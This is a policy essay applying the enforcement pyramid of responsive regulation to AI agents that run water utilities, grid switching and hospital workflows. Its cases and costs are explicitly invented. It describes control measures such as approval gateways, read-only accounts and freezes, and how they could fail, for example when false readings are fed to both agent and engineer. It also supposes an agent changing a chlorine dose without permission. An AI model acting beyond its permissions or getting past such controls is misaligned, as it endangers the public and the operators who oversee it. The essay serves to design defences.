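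The threat of a penalty has to be believable. A regulator whose only sanction is to close the town's water supply has almost no power, because everyone knows it won't do so. In the earlier example, if there were no penalty, adopting the controls would cost the water utility a net $250,000 a year. Once the regulator has found the fault, a 1% chance of a $10 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000, which is too little to outweigh that loss. A 40% chance of an $800,000 fine would outweigh it, because the expected cost is $320,000.

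A credible final enforcement step is easier to design for AI agents, because a regulator can take away an agent's control of a water utility's pumps without cutting off the water, as long as staff can still run the pumps themselves.

The pyramid also needs repeated contact. If a grid regulator visited every three years and moved up one step each time, it would not suspend a licence until 12 years after its first visit. Follow-up deadlines therefore have to be set in days or weeks, and the operator has to send test results between visits. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite research showing that a firm can profit from stalling if it expects to negotiate a cheaper deal later. Penalties that rise with delay remove that advantage.

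#### Criticisms and evidence

For AI agents, the most serious criticism of escalation is that it can be too slow. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may need to go straight to the upper steps. A warning letter, for example, would not stop an agent that could open the wrong breakers within hours.

They also argue that the pyramid works best with one regulator and one company. When several regulators make different demands, the company may not know which to follow. Electricity and water companies already complain about this problem with incident reporting rules.

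Baldwin and Black also object that sanctions based on cooperation can be unfair. A company whose agent caused a blackout might get a letter instead of a fine because it apologised, while another might be fined for arguing about a missing form.

A regulator can avoid much of this by treating the agent and its operator differently. It should remove the agent's dangerous access immediately, however cooperative the operator is, and then use the pyramid to decide how to treat the operator. An honest mistake might bring advice and a date for a retest, while hiding the fault would bring a fine. The seriousness of the violation should still set a minimum response.

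Inspectors would also need to tell an unwilling operator from one that lacks money or skill. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) note in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* that responsive regulation assumes inspectors can identify and apply the right style. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of 30 articles, found that enforcement becomes inconsistent when inspectors lack guidance and training.

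The enforcement pyramid is far more popular than the evidence for it justifies. Nielsen and Parker observed in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. Mascini suggested in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) that the pyramid appeals to practitioners partly because it endorses their professional autonomy, and noted that gradual escalation had proved hard to carry out. On the *Responsive regulation* page of his website, Braithwaite cites the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that the approach works. But their finding that combined measures deter corporate crime doesn't show that regulators should apply them in a particular order.

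Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment that moved people between two groups with different inspection rates and fines according to their past compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. The threat of closer inspection may therefore persuade some operators and not others, even when they all face the same financial incentives.

### A small water utility with an alarm-reading assistant

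The following three cases and their costs are invented. In the first, a publicly owned utility serving 8,000 people uses an assistant to rank alarms for the engineer on duty. The assistant cannot send commands, so it can do harm only if the engineer trusts a bad ranking, and the engineer can check the original alarms. The utility has one IT employee, who has never heard of prompt injection. The utility controls the assistant's account, but nobody outside the utility can see what the account is able to do.

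These answers favour guidance and practical help. The state would send the utility a single page instead of a list of 100 practices. It would ask the utility to give the assistant a read-only account and to have low-chlorine alarms that sound regardless of the assistant's assessment. A state engineer would visit once a year to test both. If the engineer costs $150,000 a year and covers 50 utilities, each utility's share is $3,000, plus perhaps $2,000 of its own staff time.

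If the account turned out to be able to send commands, or if the utility left another named fault unrepaired for 60 days, the state would escalate by ordering the utility to disconnect the assistant and name a manager responsible for the repair. A fine would be a poor next step. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that publicly owned operators broke American clean air and drinking water laws significantly more often than private firms did, and were less likely to be penalized. The order would take effect automatically, so it would not depend on one public body's willingness to fine another.

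The utility could reconnect the assistant once the engineer had tried and failed to send a command through the assistant's account and had heard a test chlorine alarm sound.

The package is most likely to fail between visits, when a vendor might add a pump-restart button in an update and turn the assistant into an agent without anyone at the utility deciding to buy one. Ampyx Cyber points out that a utility usually has less visibility into a vendor-run agent than the agent's developer does. The state should therefore also require vendors to announce any new function that can take actions.

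### A transmission operator whose agent carries out switching

Switching means opening and closing breakers to reroute power or isolate a line for repair. A mistake can cut power to a city within seconds or send current into a line that a crew is working on. Reclosing a breaker can restore power but can't undo an electrocution. The company has the money and expertise to protect itself, and it controls the connection between the agent and the breakers, which auditors can inspect.

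This case needs a binding rule from the first day. The agent could propose any switching sequence, but a separate gateway would pass on only commands that a control-room engineer had approved. It would also reject any command to energise a line under repair, even if the engineer had approved it. Auditors would test the gateway before the agent went live and again whenever the gateway changed. The company would test the agent whenever its model changed.

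The regulator would skip the warning letter if an unapproved command reached a breaker, the company connected a model it had not tested, or the agent gained an ability that the last review had not covered. It would order the company to withdraw the agent's control at once, but the agent could continue to propose sequences. Ampyx Cyber reads FERC's 2026 grid audits as a warning about unreviewed abilities, because the audits found capability beyond what existing reviews had assessed.

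To restore control, the company would have to explain the cause, show that the gateway now blocks the same command, and repeat its tests on the current model. An auditor would watch the gateway test.

Suppose the gateway costs $500,000 to install and the tests and audits cost $200,000 a year. The five-year total would be $1.5 million, a small sum for a large transmission company. Human approval adds less cost than it would at the water utility because engineers already staff the control room day and night.

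Approval could still fail in a storm. If the agent makes 60 requests an hour, an engineer has one minute for each, with no time for anything else. The company should limit the number of requests and do any switching beyond that limit by hand. An attacker could also feed the agent and the engineer the same false readings, so that both agree on a dangerous command. The gateway therefore needs its own source of information about which lines are under repair.

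### One vendor's agent in 400 hospitals

Four hundred hospitals use one vendor's agent to book appointments, manage waiting lists and send prescription renewals to pharmacies. Most mistakes are small and staff can correct many of them, but a patient may miss a dose before anyone notices. One bad update could cause the same mistake at every hospital on the same day. The hospitals can restrict the agent's accounts, but only the vendor can repair the model. Each hospital also sees too few errors to recognise a pattern.

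Most of the duties should therefore fall on the vendor. It would have to give 30 days' notice of a new model, keep the old one available, and try the new one at 20 hospitals for two weeks before releasing it to the rest. It would also keep a register of which version each hospital runs. A central team would test each version and collect error reports, while the hospitals would limit the agent's access and practise working without it.

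If each hospital's agent takes 500 actions a day, the two-week trial covers 140,000 actions. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions would show up about 14 times. A fault that occurs once in a million would have only about a 13% chance of showing up, yet after full release it would occur at some hospital about every five days. The trial can miss a rare fault that kills someone, so the hospitals would still need a pharmacist to check high-risk prescriptions.

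If two hospitals reported the same dangerous error, the regulator would freeze the function responsible at all 400 hospitals within a day. It could stop prescription renewals, for example, and leave appointment booking running. The freeze would end only after the vendor supplied a repair and the central team tried and failed to reproduce the error. The function would then return at 20 hospitals before the others.

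A central team costing $3 million a year and $40,000 of work at each hospital would bring the total to $19 million, or $47,500 per hospital. The greatest danger in the plan is the freeze, if hospitals have cut the staff who used to handle renewals. American health regulators would probably need new powers to do all this, although hospitals could negotiate a joint contract that requires the notice period and the trial.

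### How the instruments affect one another

Guidance can supply the content of a rule only if the regulator turns it into something an inspector can test. The Five Eyes advice never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access" is too vague to support a fine, but a list of the commands each agent may send is specific enough. Regulators could get such lists through what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and a company that breaks its own rules commits a public offence. This suits agents well because no regulator can know every pump and breaker, though companies will tend to propose permissive lists.

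An audit can show the regulator which utilities need help. Suppose 100 utilities fail a test of their agents' accounts. Auditors might find that 60 didn't know about the fault, 30 couldn't afford to fix it and 10 had chosen not to. Fining all 100 would punish 90 utilities that would have responded better to a warning or a grant.

The threat of a sales freeze can make a vendor repair a flaw sooner, but it can also give the vendor a reason to keep quiet about the next flaw it finds. For the earlier vendor with 300 customers, the $900,000 repair would cost less than three weeks of lost sales, so the vendor has good reason to start before the freeze is ordered.

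Penalties create the same problem for operators. Suppose a utility discovers that its agent changed a chlorine dose without permission, and the fine is $1 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out on its own, staying silent costs the utility $100,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. A utility that thinks only about money will report only if doing so cuts the fine below $100,000.

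The regulator could waive the fine when a utility promptly reports an honest mistake, and impose a much larger one for concealment. American aviation regulators have long taken a similar approach, waiving penalties for many pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver should not cover a utility that reports the same fault every month and never repairs it.

### Introducing a rule in stages to learn its effect

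Regulators often stagger deadlines across operators, but usually in a way that makes a requirement's effect hard to measure. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 required the largest water systems to certify their risk assessments by March 2020 and the smallest covered ones by June 2021. Comparing the two groups would mostly show how large utilities differ from small ones. Assigning deadlines by lottery within each size group would have spread out the work just as well and allowed a fair comparison.

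Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a compulsory yearly test of agents' accounts makes utilities restrict those accounts. It could randomly choose 100 of 200 utilities to come under the rule in the first year, and apply it to the rest a year later. Just before the second deadline, inspectors would try the same forbidden commands at all 200. If the commands worked at 60% of the utilities still waiting and 40% of those already under the rule, the rule probably caused most of the difference.

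With about 95 utilities in each group, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A study of serious incidents would need several hundred. New York's 12 utilities are too few for either study, because with two groups of six, the regulator could distinguish only an almost total difference from chance. Several states would therefore have to run the lottery together.

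Introducing the rule region by region is easier to administer because the regulator can train inspectors in one place at a time. But this approach needs more utilities, because neighbours tend to share consultants, vendors and state officials and so resemble one another. With 20 utilities in each region and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the regulator would need about 280 utilities, or 14 regions, in each group. It should still choose the order of the regions at random instead of starting with volunteers.

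Either design can understate the rule's effect. A vendor may improve its product for the first group and send the same update to everyone, or utilities in the second group may prepare early. The regulator can detect some of this by testing a sample of accounts before it announces the dates, and again halfway through the year.

The lottery suits requirements whose benefit is uncertain, such as the yearly test. If both groups did equally badly, the regulator could redesign or drop the test before the other 100 utilities had paid for it. But no one should have to wait for protection against an obvious and serious danger. For example, every utility should immediately remove an agent's access to chemical dosing if the agent doesn't need it.
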